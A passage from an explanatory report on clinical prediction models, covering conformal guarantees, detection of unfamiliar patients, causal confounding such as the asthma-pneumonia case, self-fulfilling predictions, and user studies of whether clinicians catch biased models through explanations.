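P(the list contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the error rate the developer will accept, 0.1 in this example. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, because a poor model produces longer lists. But it requires the new patient to come from the same population as the 99 patients. A child assessed by a model trained on adults comes from a different population, and might get a single confident diagnosis that the guarantee doesn't cover.

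The guarantee is also an average, so it can hide poor results in a small group of patients. Suppose the lists include the correct diagnosis for 874 of 950 patients in the majority and 26 of 50 in a small group. That is 90% of all 1,000 patients, but only 52% of the small group. The developer can fix this by calibrating on the group separately, if it has enough patients. With only eight patients, the software would have to list every possible diagnosis to guarantee 90%.

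The same idea can set the false alarm rate of a distance check. If only one of the 99 patients is at least as far from the average as the new patient, the new patient scores (1 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 2%. A hospital that investigates every patient who scores 2% or below will raise a false alarm for at most 2% of patients from the original population, on average.

### Comparing a risk score with a second estimate

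Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, describe how to calculate the disagreement between GRACE, the heart attack score, and a second risk estimate:

1. From the training data, the researchers calculate the averages and variation of the inputs, separately for patients who died and patients who survived.
2. They use these figures to generate at least a million artificial patients of each kind.
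3. They run GRACE on all of them and count how often each risk score occurs among those who died and those who survived.
4. For a real patient, they use these counts to estimate the risk again.
5. They subtract one estimate from the other. The size of the difference, U, is the unreliability score.

The second estimate comes from Bayes' rule:

second estimate = βp / (βp + 1 − p)

Here p is the share of all patients who die, and β is how many times more common the patient's score is among artificial patients who died than among those who survived. Suppose 7% of patients die, GRACE gives a patient a 40% risk, and β is 4. The second estimate is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.93), or 23%, so U is 0.17. In the study, the most unreliable 1% had values above 0.11.

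A hospital can check a model this way using only summary figures, without access to the original patients' records. The method also did better than the trust score, which compares a patient's distance from training patients with each outcome. GRACE ranked the 1% of patients with the lowest trust scores about as accurately as everyone else, and a second model, which predicted strokes, ranked its least trusted patients more accurately than the rest. Distance from similar patients therefore does not always mean that a prediction is wrong.

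However, the only patient information U uses is the risk score, so everyone with a GRACE risk of 40% gets the same U, whether they are typical or unlike anyone in the data. In this form, the method identifies unreliable ranges of the score rather than unfamiliar patients. Myers and colleagues also described a version that makes the second estimate from the patient's own characteristics, but they used the score-based version because it is easier to calculate.

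They caution that only a high U is informative. The two estimates come from the same data, so they can agree and both be wrong. In the pneumonia data, for instance, a second estimate would probably have rated asthmatics as low risk too. The tests also used only data from the GRACE registry, where about a third of patients were women.

### Shifts in average explanations

Explanations may be more useful for monitoring a whole hospital than for judging one patient. Software can average each input's SHAP share over a month and compare it with earlier months.

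Suppose the share for lactate in a sepsis model varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A difference of 1 point between two patients is well within normal variation. But with 2,500 patients a month, the monthly average has a standard error of 10/√2,500, or 0.2 points, and the difference between two months has a standard error of about 0.28. A change of 1 point in the average from one month to another is about 3.5 times that standard error, which is very unlikely to be chance. Perhaps the laboratory has changed its equipment, or the hospital has started admitting different patients.

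A hospital could monitor the inputs instead, but attributions give more weight to inputs that affect the predictions, so a change in something the model ignores does not raise an alarm. Neither approach detects a change that affects only outcomes. If a new antibiotic halves deaths, patients may still arrive with the same test results and get the same predictions and explanations, even though the model now overestimates their risk. The hospital would have to track patients' outcomes to detect this.

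Chapagai and colleagues found some evidence that explanations shift between hospitals. The DenseNet's heatmaps became less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings they could compare at Stanford and for four of ten in Hanoi. An average over all findings hid these changes, because the mix of findings differed between hospitals. The transformer's heatmaps became more concentrated overall at Stanford, while in Hanoi they changed in both directions.

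These shifts did not show whether the predictions had become worse. In Hanoi, some of the DenseNet's heatmaps became less concentrated, yet its average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the Hanoi labels were more accurate.

A change in a small patient group can also be hard to see in the overall average. If the lactate share changes by 5 points in a group that makes up 2% of patients, the overall average moves by only 0.1 points, well within chance variation. In a separate average for the group, based on 50 patients a month, the change would be 2.5 times the standard error, enough to justify a closer look. The hospital has to decide in advance which groups to follow, as it does when testing a model group by group.

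### What an alarm means for the clinician

When average explanations change, the people who maintain the model should look for a cause, such as new units of measurement or a new scanner, and test the model on recent patients with known outcomes. The change does not identify which patients get wrong predictions, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to accept a particular patient's score. Until the test is complete, the hospital may have to tell staff to rely less on the model for all patients, or stop using it.

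An alarm about one patient is more useful at the bedside, because the doctor can then rely on the examination and other tests instead of the prediction. The prediction may still be correct, and the alarm does not show whether the true risk is higher or lower than predicted.

Many such alarms will be false if out-of-distribution patients are rare. Suppose they make up 10 of every 10,000 patients, and a detector catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. A doctor can judge an alarm more easily if the software also shows its cause, such as "no training patients under 18" or "urea high for this creatinine".

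The lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that a model suits a patient group, particularly when the group differs only slightly from the training population. The best detector in the eICU age test had an AUC of 0.517, so it could have flagged most of the younger patients only at a setting that also flagged most of the older ones.

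## Do explanations separate causes from correlations?

The pneumonia data included asthmatics, so a check for unfamiliar patients would have been unlikely to flag them. An explanation of the prediction would have helped more, because it can show that a model links asthma with survival. But clinicians need outside knowledge, such as where hospitals usually send asthmatics, to judge why the link exists and whether it would hold if the hospital changed its care, because the explanation can't show either.

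### How treatment can reverse a risk

Suppose asthmatics with pneumonia are more likely to die than other patients on an ordinary ward and also in intensive care, but the hospital sends most of them to intensive care. The figures are invented:

| Patients | Deaths on an ordinary ward | Deaths in intensive care | Share sent to intensive care | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 20% | 6% | 90% | 7.4% |
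| Without asthma | 12% | 4% | 10% | 11.2% |

Each figure in the last column is an average over the two kinds of care, weighted by how many patients receive each:

With asthma: 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4%

Without asthma: 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.2%

Asthmatics are at higher risk of death than other patients, with or without intensive care, yet a smaller share of them die because nine in ten receive intensive care, which lowers the risk. A model trained on these records, with no data on who went to intensive care, will predict a 7.4% risk of death for asthmatics and 11.2% for everyone else.

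If one patient in ten has asthma, the average risk is 10.8%, and SHAP will attribute −3.4 percentage points of an asthmatic patient's prediction to asthma. This explanation would pass tests of faithfulness because it describes the model correctly. If a tester changed the asthma input to "no", the prediction would rise, as the explanation implies.

### Risk under usual care and risk under a chosen treatment

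A doctor who asks how likely an asthmatic is to die may want either of two numbers:

P(death | asthma) = 7.4%

P(death | asthma, do(ward)) = 20%

The first is the risk under usual care, and the second is the risk if the hospital puts the patient on an ordinary ward, whatever it would otherwise have done. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Caruana's *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* describes the original pneumonia model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer forecasting deaths among its customers needs their risk under the care they usually receive, because the forecast does not change that care. If the insurer used the same score to decide whose intensive care to pay for, it would need their risk without that care, which the score does not measure.

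The same problem arises when a hospital uses predicted risk to decide whom to admit, because accurate predictions can become wrong once the hospital acts on them. Suppose it sends patients with a predicted risk above 10% to intensive care and the rest to the ward. All the asthmatics now go to the ward, where 20% die instead of 7.4%. Everyone else goes to intensive care, where 4% die.

A causal diagram makes the problem visible. It uses arrows to show what affects what, and here asthma affects death by two routes:

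- asthma → death, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous
- asthma → intensive care → death, because asthma gets patients into intensive care, which lowers their risk.

The model's figure for asthma combines the harm from asthma itself with the benefit of the intensive care that asthma patients received. When the hospital starts admitting patients by score, that benefit is reversed. Asthma lowers the score, so it now raises patients' risk both directly and by keeping them out of intensive care.

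The diagram also shows that asthma may cause better survival under usual care, because the hospital sends asthmatics to intensive care. It would be a mistake to expect that benefit to continue once the hospital stops sending them there. A SHAP chart has one bar for asthma and no arrows showing cause and effect, so someone who knows how the hospital admits patients has to draw them.

### Jumps at round numbers

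Doctors happened to know how hospitals treated asthmatics, but for other inputs, the shape of a risk curve may reveal an effect of treatment that nobody suspected.

Suppose that without treatment, the risk of death rises smoothly with blood sodium, from 20% at 149 units to 21% at 151. If doctors treat everyone at 150 or above and treatment halves the risk, the recorded risk falls from 20% at 149 to 10.5% at 151. The body does not change abruptly at 150, so a treatment rule is the likely cause of the drop.

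*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) used explainable boosting machines to search for such patterns. It used pneumonia records from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and three successive versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients at one Boston hospital. The software tested whether a sudden jump fitted the data better than a straight line over the same range. It also tested for peaks, where risk rises and then falls, but ignored valleys, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle.

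- Sodium: in all three versions of MIMIC, risk fell once sodium passed 150. Patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes above 150.
- Creatinine: in the newest version, risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6.
- Blood pressure: in the pneumonia data, risk jumped when systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, dropped below 80.
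- Age: the older MIMIC data had jumps at 50, 55 and 60, which later smoothed out. A rise at 80 remained in every version.

The treatment records strengthen the case for sodium and creatinine but don't prove it. Very high creatinine is also common in people on long-term dialysis, who may differ in other ways from patients whose kidneys have just failed. Lengerich and colleagues caution that some jumps may come from sparse data and only prospective studies could establish the cause.

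If they are right, any accurate model trained on these records will rate severely high sodium as safer than moderately high sodium. A hospital that followed such a model could take treatment away from the patients who benefit most.

A doctor can see such a jump only if the model can represent it. Curves built from decision trees can, but smoother curves may hide it. The method also doesn't work for yes-or-no inputs, which have no curve, so a doctor must rely on medical knowledge to recognize a suspicious effect. In the pneumonia data, for example, after adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain.

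### Why a coefficient is not an effect

Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the mistake of reading each weight in a model as the change in risk that would follow if a doctor changed that input. The name comes from the table in which medical papers often list a model's weights.

Suppose obesity raises a person's risk of stroke by 3 percentage points, 1 directly and 2 by raising blood pressure. A model that includes both obesity and blood pressure attributes only 1 point to obesity, because blood pressure accounts for the rest. A doctor who took that point as the benefit of losing weight would underestimate the benefit by two-thirds. If the developer dropped blood pressure from the model, it would attribute all 3 points to obesity, even though the patients were the same.

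Inputs that record treatment are even easier to mistake for causes. In Caruana and colleagues' hospital readmission model, one patient had a predicted risk of 93%, and the six terms that raised it most were all drugs. They included two chemotherapy drugs and ondansetron, which relieves nausea from chemotherapy. Withholding ondansetron would lower the score but not keep the patient out of hospital. Caruana and colleagues state that the model is not causal and that experts have to infer the reasons, in this case a cancer that may not be responding to treatment.

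Some recent clinical papers warn against reading SHAP attributions as causal effects. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, whose models predict live births after fertility treatment, cautions that a large attribution to embryo quality is not evidence that improving it would change the chance of a birth. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* accepts that attributions help clinicians judge whether a prediction is biologically plausible, but says they do not show what would happen if someone changed the highlighted variable.

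### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, changed SHAP to take account of how inputs affect one another in real life. The formula for averaging over orders stays the same, but the value of a set of known inputs S becomes:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here f is the model and x_S contains the patient's values for the inputs in S. The software sets the inputs in S to those values, lets their effects spread to the other inputs, and averages the model's predictions.

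Suppose a stroke model receives body weight and blood pressure but uses only blood pressure. One patient's blood pressure puts the prediction 10 points above average. People as heavy as this patient have raised blood pressure too, enough on average to add 6 points. The 10 points can then be shared out as follows:

| Version | Share for weight | Share for blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | 10 |
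| Conditional SHAP | 3 | 7 |
| Causal, if weight raises blood pressure | 3 | 7 |
| Causal, if a shared cause, such as a gene, raises both | 0 | 10 |

In the third row, weight adds 6 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average share is 3. In the last row, setting the weight has no effect on blood pressure, so weight gets no credit. The patient records could be identical in both cases. The method can't determine which diagram is right, so the user has to specify it.

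Heskes and colleagues' method requires less than a full causal diagram. The user puts groups of inputs in causal order and, for inputs in the same group, says whether they affect each other or share a hidden cause. The software also has to estimate how the inputs vary together, which takes more computing than interventional SHAP. In the paper's demonstration, a model predicted bicycle rentals on an October day and a December day, both at about 13°C. Interventional SHAP explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, while the causal version also attributed part of each prediction to the season. Heskes and colleagues call for studies of whether such explanations suit the people who would use them.

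The name "interventional SHAP" is confusing because the method intervenes on the numbers that go into the model, not on the patient. *Beyond Binary Cutoffs*, a 2026 paper on diagnosing urinary stones, uses this version and notes that it is sometimes called "do-calculus" SHAP. A clinician could take that label to mean that the shares are effects on the patient, but this version ignores any influence of one input on another.

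Two other clinical papers combine ordinary SHAP with a separate causal method and base any causal claims on that method. *Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence* first infers hidden causes from patients' records, then uses SHAP to rank the causes behind a prediction that a lung nodule is malignant, and compares the top 20 with a reference list. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, about bleeding in the brain, presents SHAP results alongside a diagram of hypothesised causes and states that SHAP does not infer causality.

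Causal Shapley values would not have fixed the asthma problem, because they explain the model's prediction without changing it. The model would still predict 7.4%, and in the invented example, asthma would still get −3.4 points.

### Models that predict the outcome of each treatment

A more direct remedy is to build a model that estimates the patient's risk under each treatment the doctor could choose. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls this prediction under intervention. Ideally, the model would put the asthmatic's risk at 20% on the ward and 6% in intensive care, and another patient's at 12% and 4%. If only one intensive care bed were left, the doctor could see that it would lower the asthmatic's risk by 14 percentage points and the other patient's by 8.

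Such a model can't simply compare the patients who received each treatment, because doctors choose treatments for a reason. Suppose intensive care halves everyone's risk, but the hospital sends most severe cases there and keeps most mild ones on the ward:

| Patients | Deaths on the ward | Deaths in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Mild | 90 of 900 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
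| All | 170 of 1,100 (15%) | 165 of 900 (18%) |

Before any correction, intensive care looks more dangerous overall. A correction called G-computation estimates the risk for each kind of patient under each treatment, then averages over all 2,000 patients. Half of them are severe, so the average risk is 25% on the ward and 12.5% in intensive care. Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer by weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability that a patient of that severity received that treatment. Only one severe patient in five went to the ward, so each severe ward patient counts five times.

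Both corrections require the records to include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If nobody had recorded severity, the hospital would have only the misleading bottom row. The records also need patients of each kind under each treatment. If the hospital had sent every asthmatic to intensive care, the model's predictions for asthmatics on a ward would be guesses. Data from randomised trials avoid the first problem, but few hospitals have such data for every decision. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* accepts that an ordinary risk model may be enough when nobody uses it to choose treatment.

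### Predictions that make themselves come true

In the asthma example, the hospital would eventually notice its mistake because patients the model rated as low risk would start to die more often than other patients. Other models can look more accurate because of the harm they cause.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped. With invented figures and equal numbers in each group, six-month survival might change like this:

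| Tumour | Survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survival when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients it rated as unlikely to survive now die even more often. The paper proves that if everyone used to receive a treatment that never does harm, and the hospital withdraws it from the group with the worse outlook, the AUC can't fall. The proof covers a model with one yes-or-no input, and the researchers leave more realistic models to later work.

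A model's measured accuracy can also fall because the model helps patients. If a warning of septic shock prompts doctors to give fluids in time to prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm.

Calibration reveals more than AUC here, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But the same paper proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after release, either treatment did not change or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. Poor calibration after release may therefore be a sign of harm or of benefit. To find out which, the researchers recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

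The risk is greatest when doctors use a prediction to stop treatment, because if the patient then dies, the prediction seems to have been right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would leave less data to learn from, and the records would have to show which decisions influenced the outcomes.

### What a plausible explanation can hide

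An explanation of the radiotherapy model would show the doctor that fast growth lowers the chance of survival. This accurately describes how the model works, makes medical sense and is even causally true. The fault lies in using a forecast of survival to decide who benefits from treatment, so a doctor looking for an odd reason in the explanation would find none.

Clinicians noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted their beliefs, but errors that come from undertreating a group often fit those beliefs. Caruana and colleagues found a small jump in the risk of death from pneumonia at about age 86. They suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it, although the jump could also be an artefact of the model. Few reviewers would question a curve that shows higher risk for the very old. A hospital that then used the score to decide who was too frail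 to benefit from intensive care could make the undertreatment worse.

A reviewer can also remove a surprising pattern that is real. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports on 2,469 people with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. All the patients were in intensive care, so better access to it can't fully explain the difference. However, hospitals may admit asthmatics earlier in their illness, and these figures are not adjusted for age or severity. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* pooled Spanish studies of COVID-19 and found that the odds of death were 22% lower with asthma, though there was no clear difference in patients under 60.

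The two results make it less certain that intensive care explains the whole pattern in the pneumonia data, although neither shows that asthma protects anyone and neither is about ordinary pneumonia. Someone who edits the model so that asthma raises the predicted risk may therefore overestimate the risk for patients with asthma. That is the safer error when there are enough beds, but when beds are scarce, a patient with asthma could get a bed that a sicker patient needs.

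Reviewers can learn more by asking how a hospital treated a group than by asking whether the group's risk looks sensible. They need to ask this about the patterns they expect as well as the ones that surprise them. For example, they could check how often patients over 85 were admitted to intensive care compared with equally ill patients of 75.

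## Do clinicians notice the warning and act on it?

Knowing how hospitals treat asthmatics helps a doctor only if the doctor notices that an explanation lists asthma as a reason for low risk, and then overrules the prediction. Researchers can test whether clinicians do this by building a model with a known fault, showing clinicians an explanation that exposes it, and counting how many still follow the model.

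### A model that took old age for pneumonia

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the closest test of this kind in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. They had 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states assess patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem which can result from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

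According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine cases, with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged all three diagnoses for each. The first two cases came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy. The next six included an AI's predictions, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports that three of the six AI cases used a standard model and three used models the researchers had deliberately biased.

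One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia model. Its heatmaps highlighted bone, which becomes less dense with age, instead of the lungs. An explanation should be most useful in this situation, because the fault affected one patient group and the heatmap showed something medically irrelevant.

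Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed that:

| AI model | Change without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points | 77.4% |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points | 63.9% |

The biased predictions caused about 11 extra errors per 100 judgements, and the heatmaps prevented about two of them. The heatmaps also raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when the model was sound, so their small benefit with biased models may have had little to do with noticing the bias. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the biased models.

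The biased models did more harm than the standard models did good, as AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary, also notes. With heatmaps, clinicians would need about two sound predictions for each biased one to offset the harm.

Most of the lost accuracy came from lower specificity. For example, a clinician using the biased pneumonia model might give antibiotics to an 85-year-old with heart failure who doesn't have pneumonia.

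The study was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average for their professions. They were also clinicians who treat patients, and specialists in reading images might have understood the heatmaps better. Each participant saw only three biased predictions, so nobody could notice the same strange heatmap recurring across many older patients, as an auditor might. On the other hand, the researchers chose heatmaps they considered obvious, and a real shortcut can be much harder to see.

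### Doctors who did not follow wrong advice

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported a more reassuring result. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In one experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions each and typed in their three most likely diagnoses. In the other, 623 people without medical training decided whether moles were melanoma or harmless. All of them judged each image both with and without AI. The AI was right about 79% of the time for the physicians and 83% for the lay users. Each participant saw one of four displays:

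- the prediction and the model's confidence in it
- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- similar images with the predicted diagnosis
- a written rationale from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct for 11.5% of the images. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written rationale by 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that physicians performed best with the prediction alone. But the 8.1-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so we can't conclude from it that physicians do worse with the written rationale than with the prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, none of the displays changed the physicians' accuracy much.

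Lay users followed the AI much more readily:

| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Displays that helped lay users more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. Written rationales had the largest effect in both directions. In one example, the AI labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and the rationale it gave was that the mole's two halves did not match. This sounded convincing because asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that the language model rarely invented such signs and more often relied on ones that were ambiguous or only partly present.

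### Why the two studies may differ

Xu and colleagues think expertise explains the physicians' resistance. A physician can check an explanation against a diagnosis already in mind, while a lay person may use it to form an opinion. They also gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. But the clinicians in Jabbour's study were qualified too, and biased predictions still lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points.

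Another possible reason is that the physicians' accuracy without AI was already so low that wrong advice could not reduce it much. About 38 physicians used each display, and each saw two or three wrong predictions, for about 96 answers per display. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have got only about 11 right without AI. If wrong advice had made three or four of those answers wrong, the study might not have detected it. Jabbour's clinicians started at 73%, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more.

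The errors also differed in how easy they were to spot. Any patient with respiratory failure might have pneumonia, so clinicians had little reason to object to a biased prediction of it, whereas a wrong skin diagnosis may conflict with something visible in the photograph. Xu and colleagues found that people tended to do better than the AI when a condition had atypical symptoms or the picture contained something unexpected.

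Half of the physicians in Xu's study also recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour's received the prediction as part of the case.

Jabbour's study is more relevant than Xu's to faults that affect a patient group. It used biased models that made systematic errors, in one case for patients over 80, while Xu's participants saw the ordinary mistakes of a model that its developers had tried to make fair.

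### How a persuasive explanation can widen the gap between groups

The lay users' results can be used to estimate what happens when an AI is less accurate for one patient group. If the AI is right for a share p of the group, the average change in the users' accuracy is:

change = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

Here the gain is the improvement when the AI is right, and the loss is the decline when it is wrong. For written rationales and an AI that is right 83.3% of the time, this gives 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1, or about 7.7 points, which matches the improvement that the study measured. If users reacted in the same way to a less accurate AI, the changes would be:

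| How often the AI is right for the group | Prediction only | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 83.3% | +4.7 points | +7.7 points |
| 60% | −0.7 points | −0.4 points |
| 40% | −5.3 points | −7.3 points |

Below about 62%, users would do better without the AI. A written rationale increases both the benefit to patients whom the AI serves well and the harm to patients whom it serves badly. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the written rationale, because harm to a small group would barely change the average.

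Evidence on skin tone also suggests that the effect depends on the AI's accuracy. Xu and colleagues trained their models to work about equally well on light and dark skin. With AI, the gap in lay users' accuracy between light and dark skin fell from 3.3 points to 1.7. The physicians' gap fell from 4.6 points to 2.9, but neither of these two gaps was statistically clear. Xu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which an AI that was 84% accurate narrowed the gap among primary care physicians and one that was 47% accurate widened it.

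### What other studies measured

Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and note that most papers in the field focus on understanding, trust and performance. More trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. In Jabbour's study, clinicians would have done better if they had trusted the biased models less.

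Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Heatmaps and other feature attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that showed similar cases or used medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and objective measures. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile and rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias. Xu's results are also a reason for caution about similar cases, because when the AI was wrong, lay users lost more accuracy with similar cases than with the prediction alone.

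Two studies of melanoma tested explanations that named medical features. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the AI looked for recognised signs of melanoma, named those it found and outlined where they were. It diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. The 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with its explanation as well. The explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses.

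*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* also found a small improvement in accuracy. The average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse, though some of these changes were probably due to chance.

### An explanation made to look sensible

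He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested explanations of a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with the system, while senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed. Both groups became more confident. The senior clinicians' extra confidence is a concern because it came with little gain in accuracy, and a confident doctor may be less likely to look for a fault.

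The design of the explanations raises a bigger problem. The team calculated how much each input, and each pair of inputs, contributed to the recommended dose. Three medical experts then reviewed the explanations, and the engineers added penalties for contributions that conflicted with medical knowledge. The software chose the explanation that made this total as small as possible:

total = mismatch with the model + λ × conflict with medical knowledge

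A larger λ makes the explanation fit medical knowledge better and the model less well. Suppose the pneumonia model subtracts 8 percentage points for asthma, and the penalty applies to any explanation that shows asthma lowering the risk. If a is the contribution on the screen and λ is 3, the software might minimise:

(a + 8)² + 3a²

The answer is a = −2. The model still subtracts 8 points, but the doctor sees only 2 in the explanation. The penalty has made the explanation more plausible but less faithful, hiding most of the clue the doctor needed.

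He and colleagues treat agreement with experts as a strength. It may well be a strength when teaching junior doctors how to choose a dose, but it is a weakness when looking for faults in the model.

### A danger outside the model's view

A model may also be wrong about a patient because it ignores the patient's main problem. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues studied this in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), using CORONET, a tool that helps decide whether cancer patients with COVID-19 need hospital care. CORONET gives each patient a score from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge below 1. It explains each score with a SHAP chart for the patient and a plot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes, which shows some of the model's mistakes.

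Twenty-three health professionals assessed ten invented patients, five with CORONET's score alone and then five with the explanation added. In each set, one patient needed admission for a reason that CORONET does not take into account. One of these patients had kidney trouble and tumour lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells release their contents into the blood after chemotherapy. CORONET scores only the severity of COVID-19, so it would wrongly recommend sending this patient home. A SHAP chart cannot warn of this because it covers only the model's inputs.

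The explanations did not significantly change the professionals' trust, their satisfaction or how well they felt they understood the model. Wysocki and colleagues conclude that the explanations did little to help people understand the model's limits. For some participants, they increased overreliance through confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. The study also found benefits, including less automation bias and more help with ambiguous cases. The sample was small and the two sets contained different patients, so the effect of the explanations is hard to separate from the difficulty of the cases.

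### Why a visible warning fails

Clinicians have to do much of the reasoning themselves when the explanation is a heatmap. In Jabbour's study, they had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density reflects age, and conclude that the model was predicting pneumonia because the patient was old. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A sentence such as "the score is high because the patient is over 80" would have been much easier to interpret.

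A clinician who works all this out still doesn't know whether the patient has pneumonia. The prediction may also keep influencing their judgement, an effect called anchoring. Suppose a clinician would have put the chance of pneumonia at 30% without the AI, but sees it predict 90%. They might distrust the AI and still settle on 55%, which could be enough to change the treatment.

Clinicians may also have learned to ignore odd heatmaps. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 predictions rely on a shortcut, and the heatmap looks odd for 45 of them and for 380 of the 950 sound predictions. Only 45 of the 425 odd heatmaps, or 11%, would then come from predictions that rely on a shortcut, so a doctor who dismissed every odd heatmap as a failure of the explanation method would usually be right. Clinicians could also make the reverse error and trust a wrong prediction because its heatmap looks normal. In the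 cross-hospital X-ray study, the heatmaps were usually concentrated on the chest even when the prediction was wrong.

Some people take the mere presence of an explanation as evidence that the system is competent. Lack and colleagues cite research suggesting that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random. In Xu's study, three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay users benefited more from poor written rationales than from poor heatmaps or poorly chosen similar images. According to Zewe, non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

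Xu and colleagues suggest that a written rationale is persuasive because it links what the user can see to a conclusion in a simple account. A heatmap or a set of similar images takes more work to interpret. A rationale can also change how people see the image, because someone who reads "irregular border" may start to see the border as irregular.

Lack and colleagues describe a further step, in which people treat a source as an authority and accept its conclusion instead of weighing the evidence themselves. They point out that people usually learn how far to trust a machine by seeing how often it is right. This works poorly for a small patient group. A doctor who receives 1,000 predictions a year might see only 20 for a group that makes up 2% of patients. If the AI is wrong for eight of them instead of the usual two, the doctor may not notice, and may never find out what happened to some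 of those patients.

Lack of time probably makes this worse on a busy ward. But it is unlikely to be the main cause, because the clinicians in Jabbour's study were answering a survey and had no patients waiting.

### What clinicians ask for

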